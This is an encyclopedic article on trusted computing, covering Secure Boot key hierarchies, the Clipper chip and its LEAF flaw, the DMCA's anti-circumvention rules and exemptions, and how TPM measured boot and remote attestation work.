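# Trusted computing, remote attestation and the dispute over general-purpose computers

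## General-purpose computers and the means of locking them

Trusted computing refers to techniques for checking what software a computer runs and blocking software that lacks approval. Some checks happen inside the machine as it starts. In others, known as remote attestation, the machine's hardware sends a signed report about its software to a distant party, such as a bank or a film service, which then decides whether to deal with the machine. These techniques protect computers from malicious code, but they can also stop owners from running programs they choose. Companies, governments and computer owners have argued since the early 1990s over who should decide what a computer may run.

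### One machine for every program

A general-purpose computer can run any program that its memory and speed allow. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the idea in 1936, ten years before anyone could build it in electronics. His "universal machine" reads a description of any other computing machine and does what that machine would do. According to The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936*, a machine past a certain limited degree of complexity needs only more storage to do more laborious tasks.

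Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* divides a general-purpose computer into a store, a unit that carries out single operations, and a control that takes instructions from the store in order. In his sample instruction, 6809430217, the final 17 stands for addition. The machine adds the number at position 6809 of the store to the number at position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. Instructions are numbers in the store, like the data they work on, so a programmer can give the machine a new job by writing different numbers there, without rewiring it. Scientific American's *How Alan Turing Invented the Computer Age* quotes Turing's promise that the same machine could switch, unaltered, from calculating the energy levels of the neon atom to working on a problem in pure algebra.

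This makes it awkward to ban a single program. A spreadsheet and a program that copies films both consist of additions, comparisons and jumps from one instruction to another, and an engineer cannot remove the part that does the copying, because there is no such part. A manufacturer that wants a restricted device, say a console that plays only licensed games, therefore usually builds a complete computer and adds a rule about what it may run. The writer and campaigner Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, called the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". "Spyware" is a campaigner's word, and a plain signature check spies on nobody, but he has the engineering right. (There are exceptions. Some simple devices have hard-wired circuits that could never run anything else.)

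Turing's 1936 paper implies a limit on how well a computer can inspect programs and refuse the harmful ones. He proved that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice later extended the result to practically every question about what a program will do. Virus scanners still catch many harmful programs, but they miss some and raise false alarms. The locks in this dispute therefore mostly check which file a program is and who vouched for it, rather than judging its behavior. Both checks use a few cryptographic techniques.

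### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A computer that holds the hash of an approved program can therefore recognize that exact program. However, every update changes the hash, so a list of approved hashes would need a new entry for each version of every program.

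Digital signatures avoid this problem. The publisher of a program makes two related keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives to everyone. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the program's hash is 4. To sign the program, the publisher raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A computer that receives the program raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the program on the way and its hash were now 5, the remainder would not match it.

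The toy key is easy to break, since 33 is 3 times 11 and anyone who knows those factors can work out the private key, 7. Real keys use numbers too long to factor. In its instructions to PC makers, Microsoft requires at least RSA-2048 for firmware, which means a number of about 617 digits in place of the 33. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file, but not that the file is safe or that the right person had the key.

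A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party and may be used for a particular purpose. Certificates can form chains. Suppose a laptop leaves the factory with only company A's public key. Company A signs a certificate for the key of its operating-system division, and the division signs a start-up program. The laptop uses A's key to check the certificate and the division's key to check the program. One stored key is therefore enough for the laptop to accept any number of programs, including ones written after it was sold.

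The chain has to end somewhere, and here it ends with company A's key, which nobody vouches for and which the laptop accepts because somebody put it there. The component that holds such a key and makes the first check is a root of trust, and every later check assumes that it behaves correctly. One definition in *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". "Trusted" here means that other parts rely on it, whether or not it deserves that. The root is placed in hardware or close to it because a security program depends on everything beneath it. NIST's research project page *Roots of Trust* points out that a flaw in any underlying component can undo the protection above.

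A manufacturer can use these tools to set three kinds of rules. An allowlist lets only approved software run. NIST describes it under the older name, *whitelist*, as a list of hosts or applications "known to be benign" and approved for use. A blocklist lets everything run except banned software. Revocation withdraws approval from a key, device or program after its release.

### From the power button to a running application

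After a laptop starts up, control passes through several layers of software before an application opens. Each layer can check the next, so a lock can be placed at any of them.

The first means of locking a computer is the chip. A processor starts by running code that its manufacturer has fixed in the silicon, and that code can check the firmware before letting it run. *Signed Recovery*, a documentation page for firmware developers, lists Intel's version, Boot Guard, as one way to detect altered firmware. On laptops that use Boot Guard fully, the maker burns the hash of its public key into the hardware, and no one, including the owner, can change that key afterwards.

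Next comes the firmware, the software that stays in a device's memory when the power is off. On a modern PC it follows an industry standard named UEFI, which includes a signature check called Secure Boot. The firmware checks the signature of each piece of start-up software, including the small drivers on add-on cards and the program that loads the operating system. It consults two lists. One, db, is an allowlist of accepted signers and hashes. The other, dbx, holds what someone has revoked, and if a hash stands in both lists, dbx wins. (A related process, measured boot, records what the computer loads and refuses nothing.)

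Control over the lists matters more than their contents. A Microsoft support notice (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys. The platform key, at the top, typically belongs to the hardware manufacturer and governs the key enrollment keys. Anyone who holds a key enrollment key can add entries to db and dbx. Microsoft requires PC makers to include a Microsoft key enrollment key, so that it can allow new operating systems and block known bad files on machines it has never owned. After the maker locks the firmware, only a correctly signed update or a person at the keyboard using the firmware's menus can change it.

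The firmware runs the bootloader, which loads the operating system into memory and starts it. A locked bootloader loads only the maker's system. PCs have been more open, because Microsoft also signs other publishers' bootloaders, including ones that start Linux. Until recently, one Microsoft certificate covered both those bootloaders and the drivers on add-on cards. Microsoft has replaced it with separate certificates for the two, so a machine can accept the drivers without accepting other publishers' bootloaders. This gives finer control, as Microsoft says, but it also lets whoever sets up a PC shut out most other operating systems without disabling the graphics card.

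The operating system then makes its own checks. Windows requires signatures on code that runs in the kernel, the core of the system with access to everything else. It also starts one anti-malware driver before all other third-party drivers so that it can check them, and Microsoft's *Windows 8* specifies that this driver needs a special Microsoft signature. The signing rule made it much harder to develop rootkits, malicious programs that hide in the kernel. But No Starch Press' *Boot Process Security*, a chapter from a book on such programs, recounts that the rule pushed rootkit developers toward bootkits, which attack the start-up process and can load before the anti-malware driver. The best security argument for locks deep in the hardware is that locking one layer moves the attack to the layer below, but these are also the locks an owner can do least about.

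An application can be blocked by the installer, or by a tool that decides at each launch whether it may run. Companies have long used such tools on their own computers. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone's *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, written for organizations that plan to adopt these tools, says they are meant to stop malware, unlicensed software and other unauthorized software. A list of approved applications has a weakness that follows from Turing's universality. If an approved program can run other programs, as a web browser or a spreadsheet with macros can, a great deal of software that nobody approved can run inside it.

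The last point of control is outside the laptop. Many applications need a server to work, and the company that runs the server can refuse a connection. The company can require a password, a paid account or, with remote attestation, evidence of what software the laptop has run since it started. The owner can still install any software, but will lose access to the service if the company rejects what the laptop is running.

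### Owner, user, manufacturer, government

The owner is whoever bought the machine, and the user is whoever uses it. They are often the same person with a home laptop. An office laptop belongs to the employer, who may want to limit it to a list of permitted programs that the employee would rather not have. "Manufacturer" covers several companies with keys in the same machine: the maker of the processor, the maker of the laptop, and the publisher of the operating system. Governments seldom hold a key, but they can give orders to a company that does. Doctorow reported in 2011 that human rights activists feared this kind of government influence over the new PC start-up process. They expected repressive governments to withhold signatures from any operating system without a surveillance function.

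Most of the time these four want the same thing. Nobody except the attacker wants a bootkit, and Microsoft's *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance* gives protection from such malware as the purpose of the check. The dispute is about whom the machine should obey when they disagree. For example, an owner may want to install another operating system when the manufacturer earns its money from the one it supplied, or a government may want to read messages that the user wants to keep private.

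A signature check works the same way whether the key belongs to Microsoft, a ministry or the computer's user, so control depends on who may replace the key. On ordinary PCs the owner often can. *Key Management*, a slide from the 2026 conference of the Linux distribution Debian, says that most PCs come with Microsoft's keys and that the list of keys can be modified on most machines. *So you want to dabble with custom Secure Boot keys?* (Dahlberg, 2025) is a beginner's guide to replacing Microsoft's key hierarchy with one's own. Secure Boot then blocks anything the owner has not signed.

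Leaving the way open creates a problem, because anyone physically present can use the firmware menus, including a thief or an employee whom the employer wants to restrict. A firmware password helps in both cases. But a lock strong enough to stop a skilled thief who has the laptop may also stop an owner who has forgotten the password or a second-hand buyer who never had it.

Whoever holds the keys must also keep them current, as 2026 has shown. Windows PCs have all carried the same set of Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011, which expire this year. Microsoft has been sending out replacements through Windows updates. A PC that misses them will still start and run its existing software, according to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), but it can no longer receive new protections for the start-up process, and newer operating systems or hardware may eventually fail to load. Computers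 with Windows 10, which Microsoft stopped supporting on 14 October 2025, get no new certificates unless their owners have enrolled in extended updates. These owners are not locked out of anything, but Microsoft decided when their allowlist would stop being current, and it advises them to move to a supported version of its own product.

### Timeline, 1993–2026

- 1993: The White House proposes the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and leave government agencies a way to decrypt them.
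- 1996: Governments adopt the WIPO Copyright Treaty, whose members must provide legal remedies against breaking digital locks on copyright works.
- 1998: The US Congress passes the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which contains the American anti-circumvention law.
- 1999: Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft found the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to design a security chip for PCs.
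- 1999: Programmers release DeCSS, which unlocks the films on DVDs.
- 2002: Microsoft makes public Palladium, its plan for a shielded area inside the PC.
- 2005: The researcher Mark Russinovich exposes hidden copy-protection software on Sony BMG music CDs.
- 2007: The Free Software Foundation publishes GPLv3, a license with terms against devices that refuse modified software.
- 2008: Apple opens the App Store for the iPhone.
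- 2012: Windows 8 brings Secure Boot to mass-market PCs.
- 2021: Microsoft releases Windows 11, which officially requires a trusted platform module, a chip or firmware that stores keys and records which software a computer started.
- 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- 2024: Oregon passes a law against parts pairing, the practice of tying a spare part to one device by software.
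- 2026: Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates of 2011 reach their expiry dates of 24 June, 27 June and 19 October.

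## The 1990s: the Clipper chip and the law against breaking digital locks

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a plan for telephones with an encryption chip, known as Clipper, that the police could unlock. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the plan as a voluntary program to improve the privacy of calls "while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement". Nearly all buyers refused the chip. In 1998 Congress took a different approach to copy protection by making it illegal to get around the lock, and that law is still in force.

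The government did have some leverage over manufacturers. Any company could sell strong encryption inside the United States, but needed a State Department license to export it, under the same rules as rocket launchers. Matt Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in the 1990s, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials made clear they would never license encryption they could not break. Companies would be free to export products containing Clipper.

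### How key escrow worked

Two Clipper telephones began a call by agreeing on a session key, a secret number used only for that call. They scrambled the speech with Skipjack, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and kept secret. A chip would not unscramble anything until it received a 128-bit block from the other phone, called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). To make this block, the sending chip encrypted the 80-bit session key with its own permanent unit key, added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum for detecting tampering, and then encrypted the whole block with a family key that all Clipper chips shared.

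Under this arrangement, called key escrow, police who had recorded a call would open the LEAF with the family key, read the chip's serial number and send it to two agencies, each of which held a share of that chip's unit key. Neither share was useful alone, but together they gave the unit key, which decrypted the session key needed to decrypt the call, however strong Skipjack was. Attorney General Janet Reno chose NIST and the Treasury Department to hold the shares, according to a chronology by the privacy group EPIC. Both belong to the executive branch, as does the FBI, so the safeguard depended on officials of the same government being willing to refuse each other.

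### Blaze's flaw and the unsold telephones

Blaze wanted to know what stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a working LEAF. The NSA gave him a card with a later chip from the same family and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish what he found. The chip rejected a LEAF from an earlier call and one with a single bit changed. However, the receiving chip could test only the checksum, because it did not have the other chip's serial number or unit key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random blocks to his own chip until one passed, which would take about that many attempts. The phone at the other end would accept that block too. The call would then have the full protection of Skipjack, and police who opened the LEAF would find meaningless data.

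The New York Times put the story on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had still met its basic design objective and that private users were under no obligation to adopt it. That answer is partly fair, since a criminal with the skill to forge a LEAF could have used another cipher without escrow. But it concedes the critics' original objection that criminals had no reason to choose a cipher the government had announced it could read. The flaw also exposed a difficulty with any lock of this kind, which is that the person it is supposed to restrain owns the device that enforces the rule and can experiment on it for as long as he likes.

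Sales were poor regardless of the flaw. In 1992, AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device with an ordinary cipher and no back door. Government officials persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and promised to buy the devices. An FBI memo of February 1993, published by EPIC (1993), mentions 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each. Blaze writes in a photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government became the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

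Foreign buyers had even less reason to want Clipper. The campaign group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility pointed out in *NIST Comment Deadline* (1993) that people outside the United States were unlikely to buy security products whose keys the US government held. So the export license, the main reward for using Clipper, applied to a product with hardly any export market. Clipper also required a special chip, while software could encrypt for almost nothing by the 1990s. Blaze thinks the market would have rejected Clipper because of this cost even if everyone had trusted the government.

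The White House formally adopted the scheme in February 1994. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says it was dead by 1996. Officials tried again with similar plans under the name "key recovery", then gave up and relaxed the export rules by the end of the decade. The harm that police had predicted was slow to appear. Blaze notes that in 2010 they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never kept them from the evidence. That was before popular messaging apps encrypted everything by default, so the figure is a poor guide to the present. Nvidia has since cited Clipper as a precedent in arguing against controls in AI chips.

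### Why copy protection needs a law

In ordinary encryption, the sender and the receiver both want to keep out an eavesdropper. When a studio sells an encrypted film, the receiver is the customer, who is also the person the studio wants to stop from copying it. The player must contain the key to decrypt and show the film, and the customer has the player at home. Even if the manufacturer hides the key well, someone with enough patience can usually extract it and then write a program that decrypts films for everyone else. The ciphers on DVDs and later on Blu-ray discs both failed after keys got out.

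Publishers therefore wanted legal backing for their locks. In December 1996 a conference of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for copyright and patents, adopted two treaties, one for authors and one for performers and record producers. Both require members to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against people who get around technical measures. The duty covers measures that rights holders use in exercising their rights and that restrict acts neither they nor the law permits. The wording is loose enough that a country could plausibly comply by punishing only people who break a lock in order to infringe copyright.

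Congress went further in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 contains three bans:

- **The act.** Nobody may get around a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film.
- **Tools for access.** Nobody may make, import or supply a product or service for defeating such a measure.
- **Tools for copying.** Nobody may make, import or supply a product or service for defeating a measure that protects a right of the copyright owner, such as a limit on copying.

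A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention.

Congress left out a fourth ban, on the act of defeating a copy limit, because copying is sometimes lawful, notably under fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism and teaching. The omission has limited benefit because many locks control both access and copying, and a person who wants to make a lawful copy still needs a tool that nobody may sell.

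A copyright owner can sue for its losses or for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation. Someone who breaks the law willfully and for profit faces up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offense, and twice that for later ones.

The permanent exceptions are narrow. A programmer who lawfully has a copy of a program may break its lock to find out how to make another program work with it, and may share tools for that purpose, provided the information was not readily available and doing so does not infringe copyright. Encryption researchers may break locks too, but only after a good-faith attempt to get permission, and a court may consider whether they have suitable training or employment. Security testers need permission from the owner or operator of the computer. The ban was written with films and music in mind, but it now applies to many machines because copyrighted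 software runs cars, printers and hospital scanners.

### How far the courts have taken it

The film studios' first big test of the law was over DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted it on the magazine's website in 1999, and eight studios sued. His side argued that computer code is speech, that people needed such a program to play DVDs on Linux, and that the ban made fair use of films impossible. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech, but ruled that Congress may regulate what code does when someone runs it. The judges did not think fair use entitled anyone to a copy in the best format, since a critic could point a camcorder at the screen. They upheld an order against posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. By then copies had spread across the internet, where they remained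 available.

The next dispute began in September 2000, when a music industry consortium, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could remove its experimental watermarks, faint signals in a recording that a player could detect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues reported that they had defeated all four watermarks in about three weeks. They turned down the prize, which would have required them to keep their methods secret, and planned to present a paper. In April 2001 the consortium warned them by letter that publication could expose them to action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper. Felten then sued for a ruling that he could publish. The record industry said it had never intended to sue him, and he presented the paper that August. A judge dismissed the case because no dispute remained.

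No court ruled against anyone, but a letter was enough to keep the work from its first audience. By contrast, nobody had threatened Blaze for finding a hole in a wiretapping system that the NSA built and his own employer sold.

In July 2001 the FBI arrested a visiting Russian programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov, the day after he gave a talk on e-book security at a conference in Las Vegas. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe e-books. The program was legal in Russia, and buyers could use it to back up a book, have it read aloud or copy it for others. Adobe had complained to the authorities but withdrew its support for the prosecution after protests. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody and could not go home until December. Prosecutors dropped his case in return for testimony and tried ElcomSoft instead. A jury acquitted the company in December 2002.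 The verdict is a weak precedent because the government had to prove that ElcomSoft knew it was breaking the law, and a company selling the same program today would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

Manufacturers of ordinary goods soon began suing under section 1201. Lexmark's printers checked for a chip in the toner cartridge, and Lexmark sued Static Control, which sold substitute chips to firms that refilled cartridges. Chamberlain, which made garage door openers, sued Skylink over a universal remote control. Both manufacturers lost on appeal in 2004. The judges in Lexmark's case observed that any buyer could read the printer's software directly from its memory, so the chip check did not control access to it. That reasoning is harder to apply when a manufacturer encrypts the software, as many now do. The judges in Chamberlain's case set a more general limit by requiring a reasonable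 connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement, which is absent when people open their own garages.

*Chamberlain* required a link between breaking a digital lock and infringing copyright, which would make section 1201 much narrower if every court followed it. In 2010, the federal appeals court for the western states declined to require any such link, in a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. The scope of the ban on the act of breaking a lock therefore still depends partly on where the lawsuit takes place.

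In 2016, the cryptographer Matthew Green and the engineer Andrew Huang sued to have the bans struck down altogether, in *Green v. Department of Justice*. Green wanted to research and write about security flaws without fear of prosecution, and Huang wanted to sell a device for saving and editing encrypted video. With the EFF's help, they argued that section 1201 violates the First Amendment. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the law for them in 2022, and in August 2024 it rejected their claim that the law is unconstitutional on its face. The court treated getting around a lock mainly as conduct rather than speech, and it found that the plaintiffs had not shown that unconstitutional uses of the law were common enough to justify striking down all of it. A later plaintiff could still win on particular facts, but any large-scale change will probably have to come from Congress.

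### Piracy and private rules

Rights holders argue that the law should target the tools for breaking digital locks, because suing millions of people for copying is hopeless. A bootleg videotape took an hour or two to make and looked worse than the original, while a digital copy is perfect and costs nothing, and one person can supply millions. Some businesses also depend on locks. Nobody can rent out a film for two days if the customer can keep it, and a music subscription is worth little to its seller if the songs still play after the customer cancels. Congress accepted much of this argument, but it also expected some of the DMCA's provisions to harm innovation and lawful uses as technology changed, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Med. Imaging & Tech. All. v. Library of Cong* (2023).

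Critics answer that manufacturers can use digital locks to impose whatever restrictions they like, regardless of the limits Congress set on copyright. A DVD player may not play a disc from another continent, and a printer may not accept a refilled cartridge. Neither rule appears in the Copyright Act, but breaking the software that enforces it can be a federal offense. A company can thus make a rule for its customers that is backed by law, even though no legislature voted on it.

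The evidence since 1998 supports the critics on piracy. Programs that unlock DVDs are still free to download, because an anonymous programmer abroad has little to fear from an American court. Courts can more easily stop an established company, and in 2004 a court order shut down 321 Studios, which had sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops. By 2009 the big record companies were selling downloads without locks, which they would hardly have done if their sales had depended on locks. The argument about rentals and subscriptions is stronger, but even there a lock only has to stop casual copying, which is much less than section 1201 was meant to achieve.

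Online creators, as well as large publishers, now rely on the law. In February 2026 a group of YouTubers and podcasters sued Meta, alleging that it got around technical protections to collect videos for AI training, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026).

### Permission for three years at a time

Congress let the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, grant exemptions every three years for kinds of works where the ban is hurting lawful uses or is likely to do so. Some of the current exemptions, listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, let people connect a phone to another network or jailbreak it, which means removing the maker's limits on software. Others cover repair and security research.

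An exemption lifts only the ban on breaking a lock, and both bans on tools stay in place. A farmer may break the lock on her own tractor to repair it, but a company that sells her a program to do this may be committing an offense. The exemption is therefore most useful to people who can write their own tools, which few farmers can do.

Exemptions also expire. In 2012 the Librarian declined to extend the one for unlocking phones to newly bought models. More than 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress passed a law to restore it. Most exemptions lack that kind of public support, but since 2018 the Copyright Office has had a quicker procedure for renewing those that nobody seriously opposes, which has removed much of the burden of proving the same case repeatedly.

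The latest rule, from October 2024, added an exemption for repairing commercial kitchen equipment such as soft-serve ice cream machines. The Office refused one for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Register thought the researchers' trouble came from AI companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. If so, an exemption would not have helped much, since a company can close a researcher's account without relying on copyright law.

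In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office has reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions from October 2027 to October 2030 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Comments on ten contested classes are due in three stages between 7 December 2026 and 22 March 2027. According to Gayed's investor newsletter article *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026), one proposal would let owners jailbreak smart televisions to remove software that tracks what they watch. Gayed also quotes the Office as confirming that an existing exemption for nonprofit academic researchers covers breaking locks to compile AI training data.

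The exception is medical device repair, where an exemption allows independent technicians to get past the locks on equipment such as hospital scanners. Manufacturers have fought it in court for years, arguing that it threatened their copyrights in software meant for repair and maintenance (Stanford, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*, 2026). They lost on 1 September 2026, when the appeals court in Washington held that such repair is fair use (Weld, *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*, 2026).

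Eight weeks later the Office took the exemption off the fast track. Philips and AdvaMed, a trade association, had submitted new evidence that manufacturers license their servicing software separately from the machine and protect it with different locks. The Office has not yet refused the renewal, but will treat it as a new petition. Supporters have to make their case again, even though a court has just found the use lawful. In Gayed's account, one repair company, Trimedx, described having to choose between the manufacturer's inflated price and a machine that did not work.

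The officials in charge may change too. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, a bill that would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office, move several of its powers to the Register and have the president appoint the Register. Joe Mullin objects on Techdirt that this would make an already influential office more political. The bill still needed the Senate's approval when he wrote.

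### Reform and repeal outside the United States

Canada banned circumvention in 2012 and loosened the ban on 7 November 2024, when two bills became law. Bill C-244 allows people to break a lock in order to diagnose, maintain or repair a product. Bill C-294 does the same for making a program or device work with others. Unlike the American exemptions, these do not expire. But the general ban on supplying circumvention tools is still in Canada's Copyright Act, which leaves many owners in much the same position as the American farmer. (Repair statutes that put duties on manufacturers are a separate reform.)

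Doctorow wants Canada to go much further. Since early 2025 he has urged it to repeal its anti-circumvention law and let Canadian companies sell jailbreaking tools for American products worldwide. He argues that other countries adopted these laws largely to keep their access to the American market, and have little reason to retain them once the United States imposes tariffs anyway. He has made the same case in Europe, where a 2001 directive requires every EU member to ban both circumvention and the tools for it.

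He is right that trade pressure did much to spread these laws, but his conclusion is hasty. A country that already faces tariffs can face higher ones, and section 1201 would still ban importing the tools into the United States, where many of the customers presumably are.

Full repeal would also be hard to reconcile with the WIPO treaties, but a narrower law would not be. India, which has joined both treaties, punishes circumvention only when the person intends to infringe copyright, so an Indian who breaks a lock to repair her own tractor commits no offense under that provision. Canada could not simply copy India, because its 2020 trade agreement with the United States and Mexico requires each country to treat circumvention as a wrong even when no one infringes a copyright.

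## 1997–2005: how the trusted platform module and remote attestation work

The anti-circumvention law punished people who broke digital locks but did not make the locks harder to break. In the same years, computer companies designed hardware that would let a remote party check what software a PC had started. Its main part is the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that keeps a record of start-up software and can sign a report of it. Microsoft planned to build a protected area inside Windows that would rely on this chip. By 2005 it had given up most of the plan, but the chip remained in use.

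### From AEGIS to the Trusted Computing Group

A mid-1990s PC ran whatever start-up code it found on its disk and add-on cards. Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, argued that no operating system could offer security if unchecked code had started it. They presented their remedy, AEGIS, at a conference in May 1997. It divided start-up into levels, beginning with a small section of trusted code. Each level hashed the next level's code and compared the result with a stored signature before running that code. If a check failed, AEGIS copied a good version from a card inside the PC or from another computer on the network. The three researchers estimated that the checks would add about 0.17 seconds to the start-up of a PC with a 90 MHz Pentium.

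AEGIS was a form of secure boot, because it never ran code that failed a check. It would also have rejected a new expansion card or a new operating system, which Arbaugh and colleagues presented as a way to preserve a machine's configuration. This approach suits an office with hundreds of identical PCs better than an owner who wants to try another system.

The TPM is a passive chip that only responds to commands from software on the main processor, so it cannot stop a program or search a disk by itself. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, explain that antivirus software shares the computer with the malware it looks for, and malware with the same privileges can switch it off. A reliable record of what ran therefore has to be kept outside the main memory. The designers made the chip passive because they wanted to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC.

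Early in 1999 Intel gave its Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott because websites could have used the number to track people, and Intel left it out of later processors. That October, five companies founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to design a chip that would also have a unique identity. In 2003 an eWeek columnist recalled the serial number controversy and wondered how people would react once they noticed the Alliance's plans.

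By then the Alliance had about 200 members. In April 2003 Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AMD set up a successor, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), which planned to adopt the existing specifications (Fisher, 2003, *Trusted Computing Group Forms*). Tech Monitor reported that the Alliance had only required members to disclose relevant patents, while the new group required them to license those patents on reasonable terms. This made it safer for competing manufacturers to produce the same chip.

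### Recording the start-up

The TPM contains a set of registers, each just long enough for one hash. In measured boot, each piece of start-up code hashes the next piece, sends the hash to the TPM as a measurement, and only then runs that piece. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM replaces the old value by this rule:

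new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the values end to end.

A toy hash shows the effect. It squares a number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the register starts at 00 and the measurements of the firmware, the bootloader and the operating system's kernel are 21, 42 and 63. Joining 00 and 21 gives 0021. The square of 21 is 441, which leaves a remainder of 53, and the register now holds that value. Adding the bootloader's 42 to the end gives 5342, whose square, 28,536,964, leaves 49. Adding the kernel's 63 to the end of that gives 4963, whose square leaves 62. The final value, 62, represents these three pieces of software in this order.

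Now suppose an attacker alters the bootloader, so that its measurement becomes 43.

| Stage | Original measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 21 | 53 | 21 | 53 |
| Bootloader | 42 | 49 | 43 | 64 |
| Kernel | 63 | 62 | 63 | 35 |

The kernel is the same as before, but the register ends at 35. The altered bootloader controls the machine from the moment it starts and can send the TPM any measurements the attacker chooses, but the firmware has already sent the 43, and the TPM has no command for removing it. The attacker therefore needs a further measurement that turns 35 back into 62. In the toy version there are only 100 to try, and 08 works, because the square of 3508 leaves a remainder of 62. A register that uses SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, and nobody knows a practical shortcut. Restarting the PC clears the register,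 but it also reruns the write-protected code that measures the firmware, which starts the record again.

Nobody can tell from a single number which piece changed, so the PC also keeps a log of the separate measurements. The log is in ordinary memory, where an attacker can edit it. But if he changes the 43 in the log back to 42, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 62, which does not match the 35 in the register.

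### How a distant computer checks the record

Remote attestation lets another computer rely on the registers without having access to the laptop. Suppose a bank wants to check a customer's laptop before it opens an account page:

1. The bank's server sends a fresh random number, say 7305.
2. Software on the laptop passes the number to the TPM.
3. The TPM hashes the number together with the register values and signs the result with a private attestation key. This signed statement is known as a quote.
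4. The laptop returns the quote, the register values and the log.
5. The server checks the signature and the random number, compares the register values or the log entries with those of software it accepts, and admits or refuses the laptop.

The random number prevents the laptop from passing off as current a quote it saved last week, before someone altered the bootloader. The laptop's owner also can't write a false report and have the chip sign it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) specifies that the TPM puts a special header on its own reports and will not use an attestation key to sign an outside message that begins with that header.

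The last step is the hardest in practice, because the bank needs a current list of hashes for every model of PC its customers own. A PC can instead record who signed each piece of code. But a publisher that the bank accepts may also have signed an old version with a security flaw, so the specification notes that the PC often needs to record both the signer and the hash.

A quote proves which code the laptop loaded, if the hardware works as specified. The specification requires three roots of trust, for measurement, storage and reporting, and the bank cannot test any of them over the network. It relies on certificates in which manufacturers vouch for the chip and for how it is built into the PC. If someone rewires the laptop so that a genuine TPM receives false measurements, the quote will still look valid. An attacker could also forward the number 7305 to an unmodified laptop and send back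 that machine's quote, unless the bank has tied the quote to the connection.

Even a genuine quote shows the bank only that the laptop started with approved software, not that the software is safe. A kernel on the bank's list may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. The TPM receives a measurement when code loads, so an attacker who exploits the flaw an hour later can take over the running system without changing any register.

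The Trusted Computing Group lets a PC enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as the PC reports that state accurately. In principle, owners can therefore run what they like, and any penalty comes from whoever reads the report. But owners cannot make the chip report a different state, which became the critics' main objection.

### A unique key and two ways to hide it

Every TPM can produce its own endorsement key, which the manufacturer normally certifies. Without such a certificate, anyone could write a program that imitates a TPM and signs whatever its owner wants. But if a laptop used this key for every quote, a bank, a shop and a discussion forum could compare their records and see that the same machine had visited all of them. The Pentium III's serial number had raised the same problem in a weaker form, since a program can report a false serial number but cannot forge a signature.

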